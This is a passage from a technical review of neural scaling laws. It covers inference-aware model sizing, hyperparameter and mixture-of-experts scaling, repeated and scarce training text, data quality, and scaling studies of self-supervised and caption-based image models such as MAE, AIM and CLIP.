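The compute-optimal size gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company also pays each time someone uses the model. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, so over the model's lifetime the total is

$$C_{total} \approx 6ND + 2N D_{use}$$

where D_use is the number of tokens the model processes for its users. Both terms grow with N, but D adds only to the cost of training. The more people use a model, the more it pays to make it smaller and train it for longer.

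By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half the size of Chinchilla, could match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training would take 30% more compute, but processing each token in use would take half as much. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have taken less compute in total. It would also need half the memory, which would make it easier to run on a small number of chips.

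*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds this cost to DeepMind's formula and finds that the best model becomes smaller and trains for longer as the amount of text it is expected to handle in use approaches the amount it was trained on. In experiments with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, models kept improving in loss and on downstream tasks as the ratio rose. But the usual way of fitting DeepMind's formula overestimated how much the extra data would help in the longest runs. The example above may therefore understate how much text the smaller model would need.

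Developers who plan to depart from DeepMind's ratio of data to model size have reason to include runs at other ratios in their sweeps. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports that its scaling law, which accounts for the cost of using a model, could not be fitted properly from runs at DeepMind's ratio alone. In one test, the team fitted its law and DeepMind's to six models with randomly chosen designs, then used both laws to predict the loss of 1-billion-parameter models. The error was under 0.72% for the team's law and between 11.8% and 13.4% for DeepMind's.

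Meta trained Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 for each of its 8 billion parameters. By the 6ND estimate, this took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than Chinchilla required, although Llama 3 8B is about a ninth of the size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a 77-billion-parameter model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats such overtraining as a deliberate way to get a small model that is cheap to run.

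The term "overtrained" can be misleading, because the extra training doesn't make the model worse. Its loss is higher than that of a larger model trained with the same compute, but the developer accepts this because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Learning rate, batch size and sparsity

Developers also use small runs to choose settings that would take too much compute to test on a large model. Porian and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size in models with 5 to 108 million parameters and fitted a power law to each setting. They checked the predictions at 220 million parameters and then used them for models of up to 901 million. They did their largest run only once, with the predicted settings, and its loss fell on the expected curve. The search used slightly less compute than their two final scaling sweeps combined. They calculated that searching only models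 of up to 57 million parameters would have given similar settings with about a fourteenth of the search's compute.

These laws do not transfer perfectly between teams. Porian and colleagues' predictions for the models they trained differed from DeepSeek's by less than 60% for batch size but by a factor of two to three for the learning rate. Small batches also worked well only after the team changed the AdamW setting that controls how far back the optimiser averages the size of past updates. Without that change, the team might have concluded that small batches were worse.

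Mixture-of-experts models add another choice, which is how sparse to make the model. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A model can therefore store far more parameters than it uses on any one token, and its sparsity is the gap between the total and active parameters. A single parameter count N no longer describes both the compute the model needs and the memory it occupies.

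Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained more than 670 mixture-of-experts models with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. They first repeated DeepMind's analysis, measuring model size in operations per token instead of parameters. The best number of operations per token grew as C^0.54 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.46, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the budget, a developer would use a model that needs 3.5 times as many operations per token and train it on 2.9 times as many tokens, a split close to DeepMind's.

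The team then held the compute per token fixed and varied how the model used it. Each expert layer had 288 experts, of which 8 processed any given token. The designs had 12 to 30 times as many total parameters as active ones. Three designs with almost the same compute per token ranged from 5.3 to 10 billion total parameters, so comparing them on compute alone would hide a nearly twofold difference in memory.

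Testing every combination would have taken too much compute, so Wan and colleagues looked for a setting they could tune later. In 144 small runs, the ranking of ten designs stayed almost the same whatever the width of the network, so they compared designs at an intermediate width and tuned the width afterwards. They also found that the range of designs with nearly the lowest loss widened as the compute budget grew. If this trend continues, developers of large models can choose a design that suits their hardware with little increase in loss. But the study's largest budget was about a two-thousandth of Chinchilla's, so applying the result to a leading model requires a large extrapolation.

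## Limited data, repeated data and better data

Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how much text a model of a given size should train on, assuming that its developer could always find more. That assumption is doubtful because pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by about 3%, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Developers can reuse the text they have or choose it more carefully, and researchers have measured how much each approach helps.

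### Why the standard laws assume fresh text

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula assuming that a model trains on each passage once, so D, the number of tokens processed, equalled U, the number of unique tokens. A model that makes four passes, or epochs, over 100 billion unique tokens has U = 100 billion and D = 400 billion. The formula underestimates this model's loss because it treats all 400 billion tokens as unique.

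Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, describe two further problems with the formula. Its loss rises to infinity as the data shrink towards nothing, whereas even a model that has learned nothing has a finite loss. The formula also implies that a larger model is always better, but in practice a large model trained many times on a little text overfits. It memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything new.

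In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that cutting the supply from 400 million unique tokens to 100 million raised the loss more in larger models. This is another mismatch with the Chinchilla formula, which predicts the same increase for every model.

### How much human text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the best-known forecast of the text supply, *Will we run out of data?*, in 2022 and revised it in 2024. They estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, or about 440 trillion tokens at 4 bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

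Because much web text is poor, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text. They also judged that reusing the remaining text would be equivalent to having three to five times as much. In a summary of the 2024 version, they put the adjusted stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would become about 330 trillion in four years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore forecast that developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. If developers trained models on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, they would reach that point about a year earlier. The 2026 AI Index Report still gives the same range, according to Data Stewards' *AI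 Summer, Data Winter*.

New sources of human text would not delay this for long. Private messages and closed social networks might add enough for another year and a half, but using them would badly violate people's privacy. Paying ten million people to type eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The web is also becoming a less reliable source of human writing. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports signs that AI had written or substantially edited one in ten of 10,000 randomly sampled web pages.

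Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to turn to other kinds of data, more efficient training and text written by models, and did not conclude that progress would stop. In 2024 the evidence on model-written text was mixed. Training on it worked well in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, but repeated training on a model's own output could make later output more uniform and less realistic.

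### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how reusing text affects model performance. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on subsets of the C4 web pages, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. In one set of experiments, they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model size and number of epochs. In another, they fixed the compute and replaced more and more of the fresh text with repeated text.

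A few repeats did little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. To turn such results into a law, the team assumed that a model learns a fixed share of what is left in a passage each time it reads it, so that each repeat is worth slightly less than the one before. Adding up the value of all the passes gives, to a close approximation,

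$$D_{\text{eff}} = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

D_eff is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant R* was 15.4, so each repeat is about 6% less useful than the one before.

Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens and makes four passes, so that R is 3. The exponential is then about 0.82, and D_eff is 100 + 100 × 15.4 × 0.18, or about 370 billion tokens. The model has processed 400 billion, so repetition has wasted about 7% of them. Further passes add less and less:

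| Passes over 100 billion tokens | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 370 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 1.64 trillion |

The team also discounted parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text, and found that these lose value faster than repeated tokens do. A developer with limited text should therefore put more of any extra compute into passes over the text than into parameters. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula gives, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss.

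Across 182 runs, the new law explained 78% of the variation in loss, compared with 14% for the Chinchilla formula. But the team left out runs in which extra passes or parameters had clearly made the model worse, because under the new law these can stop helping but never do harm. The new law badly underestimated the loss of models that overfitted, such as some trained for 44 epochs.

The experiments also repeated the whole dataset evenly. Muennighoff and colleagues cite earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who found that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times significantly degraded the model. A developer therefore can't assume that many passes over a favourite part of the data are as safe as four passes over the whole dataset.

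Computer code can also supplement a limited supply of text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and tested them on 19 language tasks. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower the average score, but replacing more did. They suggested doubling the data with code and then making four passes over the combined data, which they expected to be about as good as having eight times as much unique data.

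### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go if text were scarce and compute were unlimited. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text, about one seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's training data. With the usual training settings, increasing either the number of passes over the data or the number of parameters eventually raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the team tuned the number of passes for each.

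The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorisation. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, but the best value for the larger models was 3.2. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned together, the loss fell steadily as the model grew:

$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula predicts that an infinitely large model trained on this text would have a loss of 3.43 nats, compared with 3.75 for the best model with the usual settings. It puts a model with 1.4 billion parameters within about 0.04 nats of that limit already, so making the model larger would reduce the loss very little.

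Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better. The models differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training text, but each seems to learn somewhat different features. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the 3.43 floor for a single model of any size. The predicted floor falls to 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grow without limit. A developer using the usual settings would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

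The 5.17 figure comes from fitting curves to the floors of other curves, some of which were fitted to only four model sizes. In repeated runs, the floor for single models varied by up to 0.02 nats. A safer figure is 3.75, because the best ensemble the team actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as using 3.75 times as much text. Gains were similar with up to 1.6 billion unique tokens, and the fitted curves imply that they would continue at larger scales, but Chinchilla's training set was almost 900 times larger.

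Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of its size. Even text from one model helped a new model of the same size outperform the model that generated it. Model-written text therefore doesn't have to degrade the models trained on it, at least when developers mix it with real text.

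Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, are another proposed answer to scarce text. Earlier studies had found that they beat next-token models when both trained repeatedly on limited data. Xu and colleagues found the same with the usual weight decay, which gave a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the next-token model. Strong weight decay lowered these to 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two models are roughly level, and most of the earlier gap came from poor settings for the next-token model.

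Random masking still helped a little. When the team also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter next-token model on copies of its text with some tokens hidden, its loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this method helps as much as having about 1.3 times the unique text, but it uses more compute at each step.

### Laws that include overfitting and paraphrase

Bryant and Liu proposed a formula that separates the effects of model size, training length and unique data:

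$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h} \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{cN^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}$$

Here L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and E is the irreducible loss. The formula behaves much like Chinchilla's when h is small, but the loss levels off at L₀ when h is large. The three terms of h represent undercapacity (too few parameters), undertraining (too few tokens processed) and overfitting (too many parameters for the unique data). Extra passes over the data shrink only the undertraining term, so reducing overfitting requires more unique data or a smaller model.

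They tested the formula on nine collections of training runs. Four were their own, covering handwritten digits, photographs, simulated fluid flow and children's stories, and five came from published studies of language models. For each collection they held back about a tenth of the runs, either those with the most compute or those with the most unique data, and predicted their losses from the rest. The new formula had the lowest error of six in 16 of the 18 tests. For the runs with the most compute, these were the typical errors:

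| Source of the runs | Chinchilla formula | Muennighoff and colleagues' formula | Bryant and Liu's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 9.3% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Children's stories | 17% | 8% | 18% |

The poor result on children's stories matters because the formula is meant for training with many passes over the same data, and this was the only one of Bryant and Liu's own experiments to train language models that way.

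Bryant and Liu's overfitting term also implies that, for a fixed amount of text, there is a size beyond which a larger model does worse however long it trains. Kim and colleagues saw no such size after tuning weight decay. Both results can be right, because Bryant and Liu's constants apply to one training recipe at a time. But a size limit found with weak weight decay may reflect the recipe more than the amount of text.

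In July 2026, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, went back to the idea of converting reused text into its worth in fresh text. Their compute–data law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(U + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

D' is the number of extra tokens made from the original text, either by repeating it or by having a small language model paraphrase it. The coefficient η, between 0 and 1, is the worth of one extra token relative to a fresh one. For repeated text, ηD' follows the same curve as in Muennighoff and colleagues' law, except that R*, a constant in their law, shrinks as models grow and as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises. Doubling both the model's size and the amount of original text lowers R* by about a quarter.

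This makes repetition less valuable for large models. If the developer with 100 billion unique tokens trains a model with 5 billion parameters, four passes are worth roughly 240 billion fresh tokens under the new constants, instead of 370 billion. The difference in predicted loss is only about 0.03 nats, which helps explain why four passes can look almost harmless in practice. Qin and colleagues find that four passes is a good choice only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that larger models should be trained with fewer passes.

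Those recommendations extend well beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 600 million parameters. To test extrapolation, Qin and colleagues fitted the law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models 2 to 20 times larger than the 30-million-parameter model. The typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used for fitting. They count this as a success, and letting R* vary did fit better than holding it constant. But an 8% error is larger than the drop in loss that Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts from doubling a model's size, so the test gives weak support for advice about models with billions of parameters.

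Training on paraphrased text beat repeating the original text only when models were small and text was very scarce. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was clearly better for models below about 50 million parameters and clearly worse for those above about 190 million. The team used only one paraphrasing model, with 1.7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better. Their compute totals also exclude the compute used to generate the paraphrases.

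### Better text

All of these laws treat unique tokens from the same source as equally good. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much the source matters. They took publicly documented model recipes and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differed in network design, optimiser and other settings. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages like those used for GPT-2, to Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger web collection filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text.

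They then trained models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years to separate the effects of better recipes and better data, which normally improve together. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding together a separate effect for each recipe and each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores.

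Most of the gain from data probably came from better text rather than more text. A model trained with 10¹⁹ operations and 20 tokens per parameter would have about 290 million parameters and need 5.8 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could supply without repeats.

Chinchilla used more than 50,000 times as much compute as the largest of these models, and the result may not hold at that scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain more from careful selection because they have little room for useless text, while a large model may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. The benchmarks were also easy and the scores noisy. Developers designed the newer filters partly to pick text that raises test scores, so the filtered collections may have helped more on these benchmarks than they would elsewhere.

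The comparison also understates the value of model research. Many changes to network design since 2019 were meant to keep very large training runs stable or fit them into memory, and they do not help small runs, which would have worked anyway. The 3.7-fold figure therefore measures how much better the recipes use a small budget, but not how much they help make large budgets usable.

Filtering text can also leave so little that a model has to train on it more than once. When Muennighoff and colleagues kept only the quarter of their text that a language model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, they had to make almost two passes over it, yet the model did better on their language tasks. Removing near-duplicates left an eighth of the text, which required four passes, and did not improve performance. Patel and Han warn that very strict filtering could require dozens of passes to train a large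 model, and that the drawbacks of so much repetition would outweigh the benefit of better text.

### Budgets when data are costly

Bryant and Liu used their formula to work out how to divide money between data and compute. At the best split, the last dollar spent on a larger model, on more unique data or on further passes lowers the loss by the same amount. The table shows their example for a fixed total budget, where the price is that of one unique token divided by that of one operation:

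| Relative price of data | Parameters | Unique tokens | Passes | Share spent on data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 0% | 2.14 |
| 10¹⁰ (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% | 2.14 |
| 10¹² (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% | 2.30 |
| 10¹³ (expert work or simulations) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 86% | 2.66 |

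As data become more expensive, the best plan is to use fewer unique tokens, make more passes over them and train a smaller model. At the price of web text, a developer can buy less than half as much data and make nearly three passes over it with no visible change in the loss.

The larger numbers of passes are doubtful. Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants to illustrate the method and did not fit them to language models. Their undertraining term also counts a repeated token as much as a fresh one. By Muennighoff and colleagues' law, 40 passes give more than 90% of what a text can yield, so most of 1,250 passes would be wasted.

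The advice to use a smaller model also depends on compute and data sharing a budget. With only 100 million unique tokens and plenty of compute, Muennighoff and colleagues got their lowest loss with 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters and a similar increase in passes over the data, which took about 7,000 times as much compute. A developer who has spare compute but can't get more text should therefore train larger models, with strong weight decay, and combine several of them if the budget allows.

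## Controlled tests of scale in self-supervised learning on images

Researchers can compare language models of any size by their loss on the same text, but the losses of SimCLR and DINO don't allow such comparisons. Researchers can use MAE's reconstruction error to compare MAE models of different sizes, but not to compare MAE with other methods. They therefore mostly use accuracy on downstream tasks to test whether features learned without labels improve with scale.

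Accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because it can't exceed 100% and two tests can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) trained DINO with and without its small crops. Leaving them out lowered linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 79.3% to 72.6%, but it only lowered the score for matching the same part of an object in two photographs from 32.0 to 31.2.

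The experiments below vary model size, the number of images or the length of training while holding most other things fixed. Features learned without labels usually improve with scale, but often only when all three grow together.

### The benchmark: a law for labelled pictures

The cleanest scaling law for image features comes from training with labels. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained transformers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion pictures, most of them with noisy labels from a semi-automatic process. They measured the error on ImageNet after fine-tuning, and also with a linear classifier trained on ten examples per category. For the best model at each compute budget C, the error E followed

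$$E = a(C + d)^{-b} + c$$

where a, b, c and d are fitted constants. Over more than two orders of magnitude of compute, the curve was close to a plain power law, but it flattened at both ends. At the top, the error approached a floor, c, much like the irreducible loss for text. At the bottom, the smallest models did better than a power law predicts. A plain power law gives an infinite error at zero compute, whereas a model that always guesses the commonest category is sometimes right. The constant d corrects for this.

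The experiments also showed whether model size or the number of pictures limited each model's accuracy. A model with about 300 million parameters never got below 27% error with 30 million pictures, but reached 19% with more. The smallest model did equally badly however many pictures it had, while the largest still improved when the number rose from 1 billion to 3 billion. Larger models learned more from each picture, as Kaplan and colleagues had found for text. With ten examples per category, the smallest model needed nearly 100 times as many training pictures as the 300-million-parameter one to reach the same accuracy.

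Even in supervised learning, getting better at the training task did not always produce better features. When Zhai and colleagues applied stronger weight decay to the final layer, the model became worse at predicting its training labels but better at learning new categories from a few examples.

### Jigsaw puzzles and small datasets

Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, ran one of the first large tests of scale in pre-training without labels. They used two pretext tasks, colourisation and a jigsaw. In the jigsaw, a picture is cut into nine squares and shuffled, and the network has to identify which of a fixed list of arrangements was used. They trained AlexNet and the more capable ResNet-50 on 1, 10, 50 and 100 million photographs, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to recognise 20 kinds of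 object.

More images helped both AlexNet and ResNet-50, and the gap between them widened as the data grew. Making the puzzles harder, by lengthening the list of arrangements from 100 to 10,000, raised ResNet-50's score by 5 points and AlexNet's by 1.9. Harder puzzles still helped ResNet-50 at 100 million images, so Goyal and colleagues concluded that existing pretext tasks were too easy to make full use of large datasets. The comparison between networks is weaker evidence about model size, since AlexNet and ResNet-50 are different designs rather than two sizes of one design.

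The value of an image also depended on the test. 14 million ImageNet images were as good as 100 million from the general collection for recognising objects, but 1 million from the general collection were as good as the 14 million from ImageNet for recognising places. A curve that plots accuracy against the number of images therefore partly reflects how closely those images resemble those in the test.

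El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021), in *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, asked how few pictures would do. They trained models on 1%, 10% and all of ImageNet, with the same number of training steps each time, which meant 30,000 passes over the smallest set. They also used COCO, a set of about 118,000 photographs that mostly show several objects at once. BEiT and the team's own SplitMask both learn by predicting a code for each hidden patch. The scores are for identifying species after fine-tuning:

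| Pre-training pictures | With labels | DINO | BEiT | SplitMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of ImageNet | 71.6 | 70.1 | 74.1 | 74.8 |
| 10% of ImageNet | 75.0 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 75.4 |
| All of ImageNet | 75.8 | 78.4 | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| COCO | – | 71.9 | 74.4 | 76.3 |

The masked methods did almost as well when pre-trained on about 13,000 images as on 1.28 million. A hospital or laboratory with few images can therefore pre-train on its own collection. But the result also suggests that masked methods can't make use of more data. DINO needed the full dataset, and with it reached the highest score in the table.

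### Masked reconstruction at larger sizes

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling*, set out to show that masked methods do benefit from more data. They trained five sizes of model to fill in hidden patches, using datasets from a tenth of ImageNet to an enlarged version with 14.2 million pictures. They also varied the length of training from 125,000 to 500,000 steps. This is the best fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy for each combination of size and data:

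| Parameters | 10% of ImageNet | 20% | 50% | All | Enlarged ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 million | 83.2 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 84.1 | – |
| 87 million | 83.6 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| 195 million | 83.7 | 84.7 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 85.8 |
| 655 million | – | 84.4 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| 1.06 billion | – | – | 85.8 | 86.5 | 86.5 |

Small models soon stopped gaining from more images, while large ones continued to improve up to the full ImageNet. The large models needed long training to benefit from the extra images. For the 655-million-parameter model, using all of ImageNet instead of half made a difference of less than 0.1 points after 125,000 steps and almost 0.5 after 500,000. Longer training did harm when there were too few images. Quadrupling the training time of the 195-million-parameter model on a tenth of ImageNet lowered its score on ADE20k, a scene-labelling test, from 43.4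 to 41.9. On the full dataset, the same increase raised its score from 48.0 to 51.1.

Xie and colleagues concluded that masked reconstruction scales with data as well as with model size. The last column of their table doesn't support this, because training on eleven times as many pictures changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Even the longest run may have been too short to benefit from the extra pictures, or ImageNet accuracy may be a poor measure of what they add. In *Delving Deeper into Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling* (2023), Lu, Jin and colleagues trained on up to 100 million web pictures and found that how they sampled the pictures rarely made much difference.

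Masked reconstruction has one advantage for scaling studies. Xie and colleagues found that its loss on held-out images closely tracked fine-tuned performance on all five of their tasks, and rose when a model overfitted. Developers can therefore use the loss to judge models trained with this method, much as language researchers do with theirs.

Singh, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of MAE pre-pretraining for billion-scale pretraining*, took MAE much further, to 3 billion Instagram pictures and 6.4 billion parameters. Their ImageNet results were:

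| Parameters | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 56.5 | 83.5 |
| 307 million | 65.1 | 86.1 |
| 632 million | 69.6 | 87.4 |
| 1.9 billion | 76.1 | 87.8 |
| 6.4 billion | 78.2 | 88.3 |

Between the smallest and largest models, accuracy rose by 22 points on a linear probe but by only 5 after fine-tuning, so the apparent benefit of size depends heavily on the test. More data again helped mainly the larger models. The smallest scored 83.5% whether it trained on Instagram or on ImageNet, while the 632-million-parameter model gained about half a point from Instagram. The Instagram runs also processed more than twice as many images, counting repeats, which may explain some of that gain.

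Singh and colleagues then used MAE as a first stage before training on hashtags. On a linear probe, a model with 1.9 billion parameters trained in both stages beat one with 6.4 billion trained on hashtags alone. Larger models were better at locating objects only when their training included the MAE stage. This stage needed few pictures. A model with 632 million parameters reached a final accuracy of 89.4% when the MAE stage used ImageNet and 89.3% when it used all 3 billion Instagram pictures.

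### Predicting patches in order

El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*, tried to reproduce the language recipe more closely. Their model, AIM, reads the patches of a picture row by row and predicts the pixels of the next one. They used 2 billion web pictures and drew one training picture in five from ImageNet. For testing, they froze the model and trained a small classifier that could give some patches more weight than others. Features from a middle layer often worked better than those from the last, so the table shows both:

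| Parameters | ImageNet, last layer | ImageNet, best layer | Average of 15 tests, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 78.5 | 79.4 | 75.6 |
| 1.2 billion | 80.6 | 82.3 | 76.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| 6.5 billion | 82.4 | 84.0 | 77.8 |

As models grew, loss on held-out images fell and accuracy rose. For similar compute, a smaller model trained for longer reached about the same loss as a larger one trained for less time, which suggested that a scaling law like DeepMind's might hold. The same settings worked at every model size. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on ImageNet alone, its held-out loss eventually began to rise, but it kept falling when the model trained on the 2 billion web images.

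El-Nouby and colleagues reported no clear sign of saturation, but their accuracy figures are less encouraging. The last increase in model size, by a factor of 2.4, added 0.2 points on both last-layer measures and 0.7 points with the best layer. The gain from the first increase looks larger partly because the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on fewer than half as many images as the others. DINOv2, with about a sixth of the parameters of the largest AIM, scored 86.4% on ImageNet in the same test, although it used higher-resolution images. The AIM results therefore support the claim that next-patch prediction scales smoothly more strongly than the claim that it is the best use of compute.

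AIM's training images also depended on language, because a filter had selected them from 12.8 billion images by how well each matched its caption. Its successor, AIMv2, uses captions in training as well. *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (2024) reports that AIMv2 improved with more data and more parameters, with diminishing returns from data in the smaller models.

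### CLIP, and how the training data change its scaling law

OpenAI's CLIP trains two networks on captioned pictures. One turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both networks so that, within a large batch, each picture's list is closest to that of its own caption. The method is close to SimCLR's, with a caption in place of the second copy of the picture. To classify a photograph without further training (zero-shot), a tester writes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for every category and chooses the category whose list is nearest to the photograph's. CLIP raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from about 12% to 76%.

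OpenAI kept CLIP's 400 million training pairs private. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, therefore trained their own versions on LAION, a public collection. They varied the model, the number of unique pairs (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and the number processed in training (3, 13 or 34 billion). Error fell roughly as a power of compute, so they could compare the exponents with those for OpenAI's models. The last two rows test whether a model can find the picture that matches a caption:

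| Test | Exponent, OpenAI's data | Fall in error with 10 times the compute | Exponent, LAION | Fall in error with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.16 | 31% | −0.11 | 22% |
| Unusual versions of ImageNet | −0.24 | 42% | −0.13 | 26% |
| Finding pictures, COCO | −0.05 | 11% | −0.08 | 17% |
| Finding pictures, Flickr30K | −0.10 | 21% | −0.19 | 35% |

Performance improved faster with scale on OpenAI's data for classification and on LAION for image retrieval. The network designs were the same, the training methods were similar, and changing the batch size made a difference of only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so Cherti and colleagues attributed the different slopes to the training data. For text, Hestness and colleagues had found that better network designs lowered the error without changing how fast it fell. Here, different data appeared to change the rate, but the exponents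 for OpenAI's data are based on only three models.

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, tested the idea more thoroughly, using 15 network designs, up to 11 training lengths and three public datasets of 1.4 billion pairs each. They fitted an equation of the same form as the one for labelled pictures. DataComp gave better scaling than an updated version of LAION for classification, but about the same for finding pictures. The third dataset, DFN, was better than either of them on both tasks.

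The team also compared CLIP with MaMMUT, which learns to write captions as well as match them to images. CLIP did better with little compute, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations on all three datasets. A developer who compared the two only in small runs would have chosen the method that does worse at scale.

Their extrapolations were close for one large model but too high for another. For a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion pairs, the team predicted 79.6% on ImageNet, and DataComp's creators had measured 79.2%. For a MaMMUT model trained on the same number of pairs, the team predicted 82.0%, with a range of 81.5% to 82.6%, but the model it trained reached 80.3%. Repeated pictures may explain the shortfall, because both large runs went through their data about nine times, while the team had fitted its law to runs with little repetition.

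### The same two billion pictures, with and without captions

By 2025, CLIP and similar models were the usual choice for adding vision to language models, because models trained without captions did much worse at answering questions about pictures. But CLIP models had been trained on billions of varied web pictures, while DINOv2, which is trained without captions, had used 142 million pictures selected to resemble research collections. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained CLIP on 2 billion web pictures with captions and DINOv2 on the same pictures without them, each at five sizes from 1 to 7 billion parameters. They called the caption-free models Web-DINO.

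The researchers tested each model by freezing it and connecting it to the language model Llama 3 8B through a small adapter. They trained the adapter first, and then the adapter and Llama together, on questions about pictures. The 16 tests covered general questions, outside knowledge, spatial and visual detail, and reading text or charts.

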